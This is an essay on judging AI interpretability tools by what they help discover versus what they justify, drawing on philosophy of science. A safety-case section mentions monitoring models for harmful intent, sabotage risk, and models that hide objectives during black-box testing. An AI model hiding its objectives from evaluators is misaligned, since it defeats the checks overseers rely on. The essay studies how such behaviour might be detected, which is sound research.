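# Should interpretability tools be judged by what they help discover or by what they justify?

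## What interpretability tools do and two standards for judging them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model between input and output. Developers design a language model's training procedure, but they do not write the rules the model ends up following. Training sets billions of numerical weights automatically, and nobody can tell what the model has learned just by looking at them. An interpretability tool is a method for using a model's internal states or weights to work out what the model represents or how it computes.

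Researchers disagree about what makes an interpretability tool good. Some judge it by the new, testable ideas it gives people about a model. Others judge it by how far its output can be relied on to support claims about the model, up to the claim that the model is safe. A tool can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

### From tokens to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the lists, and the last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of layer in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Attention layers move information between token positions,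 and MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers process the information at each position. For each token in a prompt, the model computes a list of numbers at every layer. Each of these lists is called an activation and usually has thousands of entries.

Anyone with access to the model can print these numbers, but it is hard to know what they mean. Looking for the inputs that make a single entry (a "neuron") large usually doesn't reveal one clear meaning, because most neurons respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to "smear" each concept over many of them (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*).

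For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three concepts. It can represent each concept as a direction in the plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart, so that the neurons read (1, 0) for the first concept, (−0.5, 0.87) for the second and (−0.5, −0.87) for the third. A reading of −0.5 on the first neuron fits two concepts, and the second neuron's reading tells them apart. The scheme works as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

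Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that each appear to stand for one concept. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that some of a model's concepts may have no natural description in human terms.

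### What the tools take in and give out

A probe is a simple classifier that scores a model's activations for a chosen concept. To build one, a researcher gathers texts with and without the concept and trains the classifier on the activations those texts produce. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note two limits in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A probe finds only concepts that someone was already looking for, and a high score shows only that the activations correlate with the concept, since a model can contain information it never uses.

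A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features from a learned dictionary, which may hold millions. Nobody has to name the concepts beforehand. People, or another language model, label each feature afterward by reading the passages that activate it most. The rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

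An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the model's answer to a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues train a more readable "replacement model" in which features stand in for the MLP neurons, trace the influences through it, mark whatever it fails to reproduce as error, and prune the weak links. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph had one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin.

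A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models trained to describe activations in prose. One model takes in an activation and describes it in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes false, a failure known as confabulation. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran an NLA on a text about Korean historical records, and its description named a chronicle that the text never mentions.

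In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes the model's activations, such as by suppressing one feature or adding another, and observes how the model's behavior changes. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found using a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This result makes it much harder to doubt that the Texas step affected the original answer than it would be after only reading the graph.

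All of these are white-box tools, which need access to the model's internals. Black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs.

### The discovery standard

On the discovery standard, a tool is good to the extent that it leads people to new hypotheses about a model and those hypotheses then pass independent tests. Lindsey and colleagues think case studies are the best way to judge their method's value, just as a microscope's usefulness is "ultimately determined by the scientific discoveries it enables".

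They argue that networks learn with little supervision and may develop mechanisms that nobody anticipates. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a tool as simple as a probe may be enough to test it, but they expect that forming the hypothesis will often be the hardest step, and increasingly so as models become more capable. They therefore want a tool that brings few assumptions and can reveal mechanisms researchers did not expect.

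A tool judged by what it helps discover can fail often and still be useful. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That rate would be unacceptable for a thermometer, but it may be good for a source of discoveries, provided the successes are new and hold up. Published successes are a poor guide to the success rate, however, and Lindsey and colleagues call their selected cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". A fairer measure is the survival rate, which is the share of all a tool's hypotheses that pass a test independent of the tool.

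### The justification standard

By the justification standard, a tool is good to the extent that its output is itself a reliable reason to accept a claim about a model. The strongest form of justification is certification, a well-supported statement that a model lacks some dangerous property. The two standards resemble the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's older distinction between how scientists arrive at an idea and what entitles them to accept it.

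*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) is a study of SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic researchers first released in 2024. It raises the possibility that interpretability could be a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether models that look safe in training will be safe in use, but it warns against reading too much into its early results on that point.

A proposal that Roger Grosse published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in 2024 shows clearly what it would mean to rest a decision on an interpretability tool. He sketched three possible safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting, and one of them relies on interpretability. In that sketch, researchers first identify "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If those features activate more than a handful of times in deployment, the company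 withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. A false alarm would make the company withdraw a sound model, and a miss would leave a dangerous one running. Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asks how anyone would find the features, since they almost never activate on harmless text and current labelling methods need examples of a feature being active. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum post about the proposal, quotes Grosse's statement that none of the three sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

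Regulators add to the demand. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that recent AI laws and frameworks call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. Black-box testing cannot supply this evidence, because a model that hides an objective during the test leaves the same record as a model that has none. That is a good reason to look inside the model, though present tools may not settle the matter. Seth and Sankarapu call interpretability necessary but not yet sufficient. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness among the qualities that such evidence needs. A striking case study may have most of these, but it will almost always lack coverage.

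### Ten odd features

Suppose an auditor runs an SAE on a new model and the tool flags ten features that look out of place. The auditor spends a day testing each one with interventions and new prompts. Three lead to confirmed faults, and the other seven turn out to be noise.

The tool has done well as a source of leads. The dictionary that Lindsey and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and an auditor picking at random from a list of that size could work for years without finding any of the three. The seven failures took a week of work but did no other harm, because the follow-up tests ruled them out. However, if an afternoon of ordinary black-box testing would have exposed the same three faults, the SAE added little, even by the discovery standard.

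The same result is nearly useless as a certificate. An auditor who had acted on the flags without checking them would have been wrong seven times in ten. The flags also don't show how many faults the tool missed. The auditor's notes would look the same whether the model had three faults and the tool caught them all, or it had thirty and the tool missed twenty-seven. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, makes a similar point about studies that trace a model's refusals to particular internal directions or layers. Researchers can use such findings to design tests of whether a safeguard holds up under new attacks, but the findings do not certify the model's overall safety.

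### Three questions

People arguing about interpretability often conflate three questions that are separate in the auditor's result: whether the tool suggests good hypotheses, whether a given hypothesis is true, and whether the model is safe if the tool finds no problem.

Judging a tool by what it helps discover requires a record of many uses, because a single success isn't enough evidence. The record needs to show how many leads the tool produced, how many held up when tested, and whether people would have thought of them anyway.

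Whether a hypothesis is true depends only on the model, so a confabulating NLA can lead an investigator to something true, and a usually dependable probe can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues complain that conflating hypotheses with conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace" in the field. They cite a study of BERT, an early language model from Google, in which human annotators read dramatically different meanings into the same activation directions depending on which set of texts the examples came from, even though each reading had looked convincing on its own data.

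Even an intervention can be a less independent test than it looks. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their procedure holds the activations before a chosen layer at fixed values, so the direct effects for features in those layers are bound to agree with the graph. They give most weight to changes in the model's final output, which the procedure does not fix in advance.

Null results are a separate issue, because a tool can miss things for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. In work that Sharkey and colleagues describe, SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had them. An auditor using an SAE trained on general text could search for refusal and find nothing, even though the model regularly refuses harmful requests.

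How strongly a clean result counts against a flaw depends on the tool's sensitivity, the probability that it reports a flaw when one is present. Suppose an auditor starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, uses a tool with a sensitivity of 30%, and checks every flag well enough to discard the false alarms. If nothing turns up, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.80), or about 15%. With a sensitivity of 99%, it would fall to about 0.25%. The survival rate of the tool's hypotheses does not affect this calculation. Lindsey and colleagues say that if a search with their own method found no problems, it would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed the problem. Measuring a tool's sensitivity requires models in which someone has deliberately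 planted flaws, because the number of missed flaws in ordinary models is unknown.

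## The debate over discovery and justification in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether how a scientist arrives at an idea matters to how good the idea is. The terms of the debate come from Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He observed that actual thinking is vague, skips steps and almost never follows the route logic prescribes. He therefore left the study of actual thinking to psychologists and argued that philosophers should build a "rational reconstruction", a version of the reasoning in which every step is justified. He contrasted how a thinker finds a theorem with how the same thinker presents it to the public. The first belongs to what he called the context of discovery, and the second comes close to the context of justification.

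Richardson's *Freedom in a Scientific Society* emphasizes that Reichenbach wanted scientists to be free to conjecture as they liked, provided they then put their claims in a form that other people could check.

Karl Popper drew the line more sharply in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, which first appeared in German in 1934. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* quotes the passage in which he compares a new theory to a musical theme. How either occurs to someone may interest psychologists, he writes, but it is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". Logical analysis applies only once the idea exists, when people can ask whether it is testable and whether it contradicts anything else they accept. Laudan (1980), in *Why was the Logic of Discovery Abandoned?*, remarks that Popper denies in the book that its title refers to anything. Reichenbach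 agreed with Popper that there is no logic of discovery. Arabatzis, in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery and the context of justification*, cites Reichenbach's later statement that no logical rules exist for building a "discovery machine" to replace the genius.

Even if discovery has no logic, we can still judge which tools are good for it. Popper denied that any rules lead from evidence to a new theory, but an investigator doesn't need such rules to count how often a method leads to ideas that pass their tests.

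### Whether discovery involves reasoning

Norwood Russell Hanson argued in the late 1950s that scientists reason their way to hypotheses before they test them. He took up what the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, which is reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. In Hanson's version, a scientist observes astonishing phenomena and notices that they would be unsurprising if a hypothesis of a certain type were true. The scientist then has good reason to work out a hypothesis of that type. Hanson's main example was Johannes Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse.

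The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to Hanson's pattern of reasoning. Historians no longer accept his account of Kepler. The pattern is also too permissive, because many hypotheses will explain the same surprising facts, and it doesn't explain how anyone thinks of the hypothesis. Laudan concluded that Hanson had described a method for evaluating hypotheses and mislabelled it as discovery. If Laudan is right, Hanson did not find a logic of discovery, but he did identify a way of evaluating hypotheses before testing them that Reichenbach and Popper had largely left out of their accounts.

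Herbert Simon and other early AI researchers treated discovery as a search problem. They wrote programs that used heuristics, which are rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing a result. One program, BACON, looked for regularities in tables of numbers and could reproduce Kepler's third law of planetary motion. Its task was much easier because people had already chosen the relevant data and the form of law to look for. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from such work that if one set of heuristics is more effective than another, a theory of discovery can prescribe how people should search. The discovery standard applies the same idea to interpretability tools.

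Thomas Kuhn doubted that discovery and justification can be separated in practice. His example was the discovery of oxygen in the 1770s. Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley each produced the gas, but Scheele did not publish his work until after 1777, and Priestley did not recognize it as a new kind of gas. Antoine Lavoisier presented a new theory of combustion in 1777, but he took oxygen to be a "principle of acidity" and not a chemical element. Kuhn argued that nobody can pick out one of these events as the discovery, because discovering something means recognizing "both that something is and what it is". Establishing what something is takes evidence and argument, so some of the justification must come before anyone can speak of a discovery.

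The same applies to a report that a tool has "discovered" a hidden objective in a model, since the word implies that the objective is real. "Suggested" would be more accurate unless someone has tested the finding.

Some of this debate arises because philosophers have used the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" for several different distinctions, which Paul Hoyningen-Huene tried to separate. Many readers take the two contexts to be successive stages of research, although Laudan says Reichenbach did not mean that. Others take them to be two activities, conceiving a theory and assessing it, or a division of labor in which psychologists and historians study discovery and philosophers study justification. Hoyningen-Huene suggested keeping only the distinction between two perspectives, one that describes what scientists did and one that evaluates whether their claims are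 warranted.

Kuhn's history casts doubt on the idea that discovery and justification are successive stages, but it doesn't undermine Hoyningen-Huene's distinction between description and evaluation. Even if a historian shows that Lavoisier's experiments and arguments were thoroughly mixed together, a chemist can still ask whether they supported his theory. Calling a tool good at discovery is also an evaluation, so the discovery standard is evaluative despite its name.

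### The context of pursuit

In 1977 Larry Laudan proposed that scientists appraise theories in two ways. Fischer, in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, calls these the context of acceptance, where scientists choose which theory to treat as true, and the context of pursuit, where they decide which one to work on. The two decisions can differ. For example, the 19th-century chemist Edward Frankland refused to accept the atomic theory as true but kept using it "as a useful ladder".

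Laudan suggested that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is making faster progress at solving problems than its rivals, a rule that von Eckardt (1990) summarizes and criticizes in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. A young tradition with few results can meet this condition even when there is better reason to believe an older one.

Fischer extends the idea from theories to experiments, which scientists also undertake because they expect them to be fruitful. The idea extends naturally to interpretability tools. An auditor who reads a tool's output can first decide whether to spend time on it, and decide later whether to believe it. The first decision depends on more than the chance that the output is true. Testing a lead is worthwhile when p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance that the lead holds up, V is the value of knowing about it if it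 does, and c is the time and resources the test requires.

Suppose each test takes a day. A lead with a 2% chance of exposing a flaw worth 200 days' work to catch has an expected value of four days, so the auditor should test it even though it is almost certainly false. A lead with a 60% chance of confirming a quirk worth half a day has an expected value of only 0.3 days, so the auditor should skip it, although it is probably true. A tool's survival rate is therefore only a partial measure of its worth, because a tool that produces only safe, trivial hypotheses could have an excellent one.

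How much a tool helps also depends on how well the auditor does without it. In the earlier example, three of an SAE's ten flagged features led to real faults, or one fault for every 3.3 days of testing. Without the tool, finding a fault takes 20 days on average if one in 20 of the auditor's own hunches is right, but four days if one in four is right. In the second case, the tool saves less than a day per fault.

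According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner calls judgments of this kind weak evaluations, which give reasons to regard a hypothesis as promising. Strong evaluations give reasons to accept it as at least approximately true.

### The track-record objection

A supporter of the justification standard can reply that "this tool is good at discovery" is a claim that needs justifying like any other. The evidence for it has to be the tool's track record, so the discovery standard seems to rest on justification.

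The objection is correct, but the evidence it requires is hard to get. A new tool has no record, and *What Should We Do in Science?* raises the same difficulty about research programs, which cannot have had much success before anyone has developed them. Laudan did not leave a method for assessing such a record either. He worked out principles for assessing scientific methods, but *Rationally warranted promise* notes that he never applied them to pursuit. A record can also go out of date, because a tool that produced good leads on last year's models may do worse on a model with a different design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says only that strategies biologists have used successfully to discover mechanisms "may prove useful" in future biological research.

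Using a tool to confirm its own leads can also be circular. Richardson retells an example from Reichenbach that shows one way to avoid this. An engineer pours gas into a vacuum tube and sees an unexpected rise in the current. Before believing in a new effect, the engineer checks the wires and batteries, then swaps in a tube whose behavior is familiar. If the apparatus gives the usual reading with that tube, the surprising reading deserves more attention. Researchers can check an interpretability tool in the same way by trying it on a model whose contents they know from another source, such as how they trained it.

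Even when both sides accept that a tool needs a track record, they differ about which claim the record has to support. Under the discovery standard, it has to support a claim about the tool, that its leads hold up often enough and are valuable enough to be worth testing. The justification standard concerns claims about the model, which the tool's output has to support without further testing. If 30% of a tool's leads survive testing, that rate could be ample evidence for the first kind of claim but far too low for the second.

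The gap between the discovery and justification standards narrows as tools improve. If 99 out of 100 of a tool's leads had held up on models much like the one being audited, an auditor could reasonably accept the next lead untested. For positive findings, the standards therefore differ mainly in how reliable they require a tool to be. They differ more when a tool finds nothing, because the value of that result depends on the tool's sensitivity rather than on the share of its leads that hold up.

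### Opaque networks as guides

Philosophers worry that nobody can justify a claim by pointing to a neural network whose reasoning is unintelligible, yet scientists keep making progress with such networks. Duede (2022) uses Reichenbach's distinction to reconcile the two in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*. Duede argues that opacity is a problem when people treat a network's output as a finding, as a doctor might with a diagnosis, but matters much less when they use the output to decide what to investigate.

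His main case comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between two kinds of knot property, one geometric and one algebraic, but had no precise idea of what it was. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from a knot's geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, where chance would have given 25%, so some relationship probably existed. The researchers then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input and found that three quantities mattered most. From these they defined a new property, the "natural slope", and conjectured how it was related to the signature. They constructed knots that broke the first version of the conjecture, revised it, and proved this theorem for every hyperbolic knot K:

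|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, c is a constant, and vol and inj measure the volume of the space around the knot and how narrow that space becomes. The inequality limits the difference between the slope and twice the signature to an amount that depends on the geometry. The proof does not rely on the network, so the theorem would be just as secure if the network had been badly trained and the mathematicians had reached the same conjecture by luck.

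Measuring the network's sensitivity to its inputs is a simple form of interpretability, which seems to count against the claim that the network's opacity made no difference. Duede answers that the researchers could have found the three quantities by trying combinations of inputs one after another, so the method only saved computation. That is a fair answer to a question about justification, but if tools are judged by what they help discover, avoiding a long search is a large part of their purpose.

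Duede's second case, on earthquakes, is less clear-cut. Researchers trained a network to forecast where aftershocks would occur. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a forecast ranks a place that had an aftershock above one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5, existing theory scored 0.583, and the network scored 0.85. The researchers then searched known physical quantities for matches to the network's forecasts, and three that geophysicists had not considered relevant explained nearly all the variation in those forecasts. But they had picked the quantities for matching the network, so the match is weak evidence about earthquakes. If the network had learned an artifact of the data, the quantities could have matched that artifact. Duede therefore rests the case for the revised theory on other grounds, including its fit with basic physics and its better predictions.

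His argument carries over to interpretability tools that are themselves opaque. An NLA, for example, consists of two language models, and researchers can test what its description suggests without understanding how it produced the description. But the test will usually be weaker than the mathematicians' proof, because researchers normally have to test a hypothesis about a language model with experiments, which cover only the prompts and conditions they have tried.

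### Explanation as exploration

Duede treats interpretability mainly as something scientists need for justification. Zednik and Boelsen (2020) argue in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that it is also a way of finding new hypotheses. They describe three exploratory uses for explainable AI, the broader field of methods for making a model's outputs understandable.

The first use is to find out what a model has learned to track. Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records, might rely on real causes of diabetes or on incidental patterns in who gets tested. A method that ranks its inputs by importance could help tell these apart, and might also reveal a risk factor that nobody had noticed. The second use is to look for causes by finding which changes to the inputs would change the prediction. If changing a patient's inputs to show a lower weight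 and no sleep apnea reduced the predicted risk of diabetes, doctors might investigate whether weight and sleep apnea interact. Both examples are hypothetical, and Zednik and Boelsen acknowledge that such causal conclusions are insecure because the model may be wrong about the world.

Their example of the third use is an actual study in which Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues compared an object-recognition network with the human brain. The researchers recorded how both responded to 118 images. For every pair of images, they calculated how different the two responses were, which gave a 118-by-118 grid for each layer of the network and matching grids for regions of the brain and for moments in time. Comparing the grids showed that the network's layers corresponded to successive stages of human vision. It also produced new evidence that the parietal cortex, a region toward the top and back of the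 brain, helps categorize what people see.

In all three uses the model is a means of learning about something else. An auditor wants to know about the model itself, and Zednik and Boelsen point out that this makes some inferences much safer. If raising the income figure in a bank's credit-scoring model raises the score, then income affects that model's score, whatever is true of borrowers. This inference is safe because it comes from running the model and observing the result. Inferences from a tool that translates activations into features or prose are less secure, since the translation may be wrong.

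### Strategies from the life sciences

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study trained networks as biologists study organisms. They object that most explainable AI produces separate explanations for separate situations, and that collecting these explanations will not show how a system works as a whole. Biologists break a function down into smaller functions (decomposition), work out which part of the organism performs each one (localization), and put the parts back together to see whether they behave as expected (recomposition).

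Their example is a study by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers generated pictures that made individual neurons respond as strongly as possible, then sorted the neurons into families by what the pictures seemed to show. Some neurons appeared to detect curves. When the researchers traced the connections backward, they found that earlier neurons detected line fragments, which later neurons combined into lines and then curves. The circuit involved more than 50,000 parameters, but they could describe it in a few sentences.

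The generated pictures alone would have been poor evidence, because someone hoping to see curve detectors could easily see them there. The neurons might have responded only to a few familiar curved objects, so the team tested them on ordinary photographs and then on artificial curves with varying fills and colors. The neurons kept responding to the curves. One researcher also built a curve detector to the proposed design by setting the connection weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original. These tests gave the researchers reason to accept a hypothesis that the pictures had made worth pursuing.

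Kästner and Crook expect research into models' internals to help with safety, since nobody can test a system on every input. They point to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not made this error foreseeable. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and predict.

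Kästner and Crook also consider whether the approach can scale to large models. They answer that researchers can look for patterns that recur across a network without examining every parameter, and that findings about one language model may well carry over to another. If findings do carry over, a tool's track record might too, but that has to be checked for each new kind of model. They also suggest that some degree of mechanistic explanation might reasonably be a precondition for adopting consequential AI systems. That would turn a research practice into a test that systems have to pass, and such a test could require a lot of evidence. The curve study needed artificial images, photographs and a hand-built replica to establish what one circuit does in the early layers of an image classifier.

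## Abductive inference and the worth of a surprising hypothesis

Peirce set out abduction in three steps:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If a hypothesis, A, were true, C would be "a matter of course".
3. So there is "reason to suspect that A is true".

This pattern is as permissive as Hanson's. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, gives the example of a burning object that goes out in a vacuum. This is bound to happen if burning consists of combining with oxygen, as Lavoisier held. It is also bound to happen if burning releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, since a vacuum has no air to receive it. The theories contradict each other, yet Peirce's schema gives some reason to suspect that each is true.

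An auditor can easily end up in the same position. Suppose a chatbot refuses a harmless question about killing weeds, and an SAE shows that a feature labelled "violence" was active. The refusal would be a matter of course if the model had mistaken the question for a violent request, but also if it avoided all advice about toxic chemicals and the feature had merely responded to the word "killing". The auditor has reason to suspect both explanations and can test them by asking about "removing" weeds.

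Peirce called abduction the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the hypothesis, A, already appears in the second step of the inference, so someone must have thought of it beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, Frankfurt also considered treating abduction as a filter that selects which existing hypotheses deserve a test. He rejected this reading because infinitely many hypotheses could account for any given fact, and a filter that lets them all through is useless. But according to the same entry, a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, so perhaps only a handful would pass.

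If abduction is a filter, the hypotheses must come from elsewhere, and interpretability tools are one possible source. For example, an attribution graph led Lindsey and colleagues to the unexpected idea that a model plans its rhymes. In Peirce's scheme, researchers would then use deduction to derive predictions from the hypothesis, and induction to judge it by checking those predictions.

### Inference to the best explanation

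Most philosophers now use "abduction" for a stronger kind of reasoning, which Gilbert Harman named "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. Harman argued that people may infer that a hypothesis is true if it would explain the evidence better than any rival. He suggested that better explanations are simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and that they explain more, but he left the details open.

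Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, distinguishes the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely to be correct but gives almost no understanding. Lipton argues that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

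His main example is Ignaz Semmelweis's investigation of childbed fever in a 19th-century hospital. Nearly all the cases were in one of two maternity wards, which ruled out causes common to both, such as an epidemic in the district. Medical students examined women in the first ward straight after performing autopsies, and Semmelweis inferred that they were carrying the infection. When he had them disinfect their hands, the fever in that ward subsided. His hypothesis explained why women fell ill in one ward rather than the other, and before the disinfection rather than after it. The auditor uses the same method with the two questions about weeds. An explanation of the refusal should account for why the model refuses one wording and not the other.

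Peirce concludes only that there is reason to suspect that a hypothesis is true, which is all the discovery standard requires of a tool's output. The justification standard requires Harman's stronger conclusion, that the hypothesis is true. When a tool produces a compelling story, researchers can easily mistake the first conclusion for the second. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case in which two research teams studied how the same model performed the same algorithmic task. Each team's explanation appeared valid, but the mechanisms they described were inconsistent with each other.

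### The bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that inference to the best explanation only ranks the hypotheses people have proposed. If none of them is true, the top-ranked one is just "the best of a bad lot". Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, stress that this objection holds even if the best explanation of the evidence is generally true, because people can choose only from the explanations they have thought of.

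Kyle Stanford argued that this happens often in science. As Votsis summarizes in a review of Stanford's 2006 book, scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence supported about as well as the theories they held. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. In one case Dellsén describes, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a different theory of heredity in the 19th century. All three theories were false, and nobody formulated the chromosome theory until the early 20th century. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* disputes that such history shows that any particular field has unconceived alternatives today, but maintains that defenders of current theories should provide evidence that there probably aren't any.

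Lipton replied to van Fraassen that scientists can rank hypotheses reliably only if their background beliefs are mostly true, and that they must have arrived at those beliefs by thinking of true hypotheses earlier. Dellsén answers that scientists can rank hypotheses sensibly in light of their beliefs even when those beliefs are false. For example, geologists at first rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift partly because the geophysics of the time implied that continents could not move so fast, and they reversed their ranking once the geophysics changed. Lipton's reply is even less reassuring for interpretability, where researchers have few settled background beliefs about how large models work.

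Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, attributes the problem to carelessness. In his example, someone who is already angry with one roommate finds a mess in the kitchen and blames that roommate without ever thinking of the other. Davey argues that people may infer an explanation only if it beats every alternative easily available to them, including any they would think of if they calmed down or asked a knowledgeable friend. This rule works well for the kitchen but helps less with heredity, because the chromosome theory was not easily available to Darwin. The rule concerns whether a belief is justified, and a justified belief can still be false. That may be acceptable in epistemology, but it means a company could release a dangerous model while justifiably believing it to be safe.

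Other philosophers have tried changing the rule. One proposal is to accept the best explanation only if it is also "good enough", but Dellsén points out that scientists presumably thought their abandoned theories were good enough too. Another is to conclude only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. Dellsén thinks this is too weak for many decisions. Climate policy, for example, relies on the belief that human activity is warming the planet, not just that this is the best theory available. One could also complete the list of explanations by adding "none of the above". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains, that hypothesis generally makes no concrete predictions, so nobody can say how well it explains anything.

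### What a longer list is worth

If the main danger is that the true explanation is missing from an auditor's list of hypotheses, a tool that lengthens the list could be very valuable. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the true explanation of a model's behavior is on the list, and a 90% chance that the auditor will pick it out if it is. The auditor then finds the truth 36% of the time, and better testing could raise this only to 40%. A tool that raised the chance of the truth being on the list to 70% could raise the auditor's success rate to 63%. However, longer lists are harder to sort. If the chance of picking out the truth fell from 90% to 50%, the success rate would be 35%, slightly worse than without the tool.

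The additions also have to be ideas the auditor would otherwise have missed, because a hundred variations on one familiar idea barely improve the chance that the truth is on the list. Tools can leave out hypotheses too. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses an SAE is committed to the theory that features are sparse (few are active at once) and linear (each corresponds to a direction in the activations). The SAE may miss anything the model represents in another way. Using two tools with different assumptions may therefore widen the list more than using a larger version of one tool.

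A failed search for rival explanations can also support an existing hypothesis. Dellsén argues that repeated failures to find a better explanation make it more plausible that there isn't one. An auditor who has searched hard for a better explanation with a good tool and found none therefore has more reason to accept the original, though how much more depends on the tool's sensitivity.

The bad-lot objection is most damaging to certification. If auditors conclude that a model is safe because they have ruled out every danger they could think of, they are making what Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, calls an eliminative inference, which reaches a conclusion by excluding all its competitors. The inference fails if the list of dangers omitted even one real one. A tool can meet the discovery standard by adding some of the missing possibilities,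 even if nobody knows whether the list is complete.

### Scoring surprise

A survival rate counts safe and surprising hypotheses equally, so a measure of surprise from information theory is useful here. A tool scores log₂(1/p) bits for a hypothesis that passes its test, where p is the probability informed people gave it beforehand, and zero for one that fails. A hypothesis that passes scores 1 bit if p was 50%, 2 bits if it was 25%, and about 4.3 bits if it was 5%.

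Two imaginary tools each offer 20 hypotheses. Each of tool A's hypotheses had a 50% chance of being true, and 18 survive. Each of tool B's had a 5% chance, and four survive. Tool A's survival rate is much higher, at 90% against 20%, but the surprise scores are nearly equal, at 18 bits for tool A and about 17.3 for tool B.

Anyone can raise this score by running more tests, which is a serious flaw. A person with no tool could write down 400 random guesses that each had a 5% chance of being true. About 20 would survive testing and together earn roughly 86 bits, far more than either tool earned, even though the guesser had no insight into the model.

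A fair comparison allows the guesser as many tests as the tool. The table below compares them at 20 tests each, using the same invented numbers and assuming that every test result is correct.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each hypothesis beforehand | 50% | 5% |
| Survivors out of 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Surprise score | 18.0 bits | 17.3 bits |
| Survivors expected from guessing | 10 | 1 |
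| Score expected from guessing | 10.0 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Gain over guessing | 8.0 bits | 13.0 bits |

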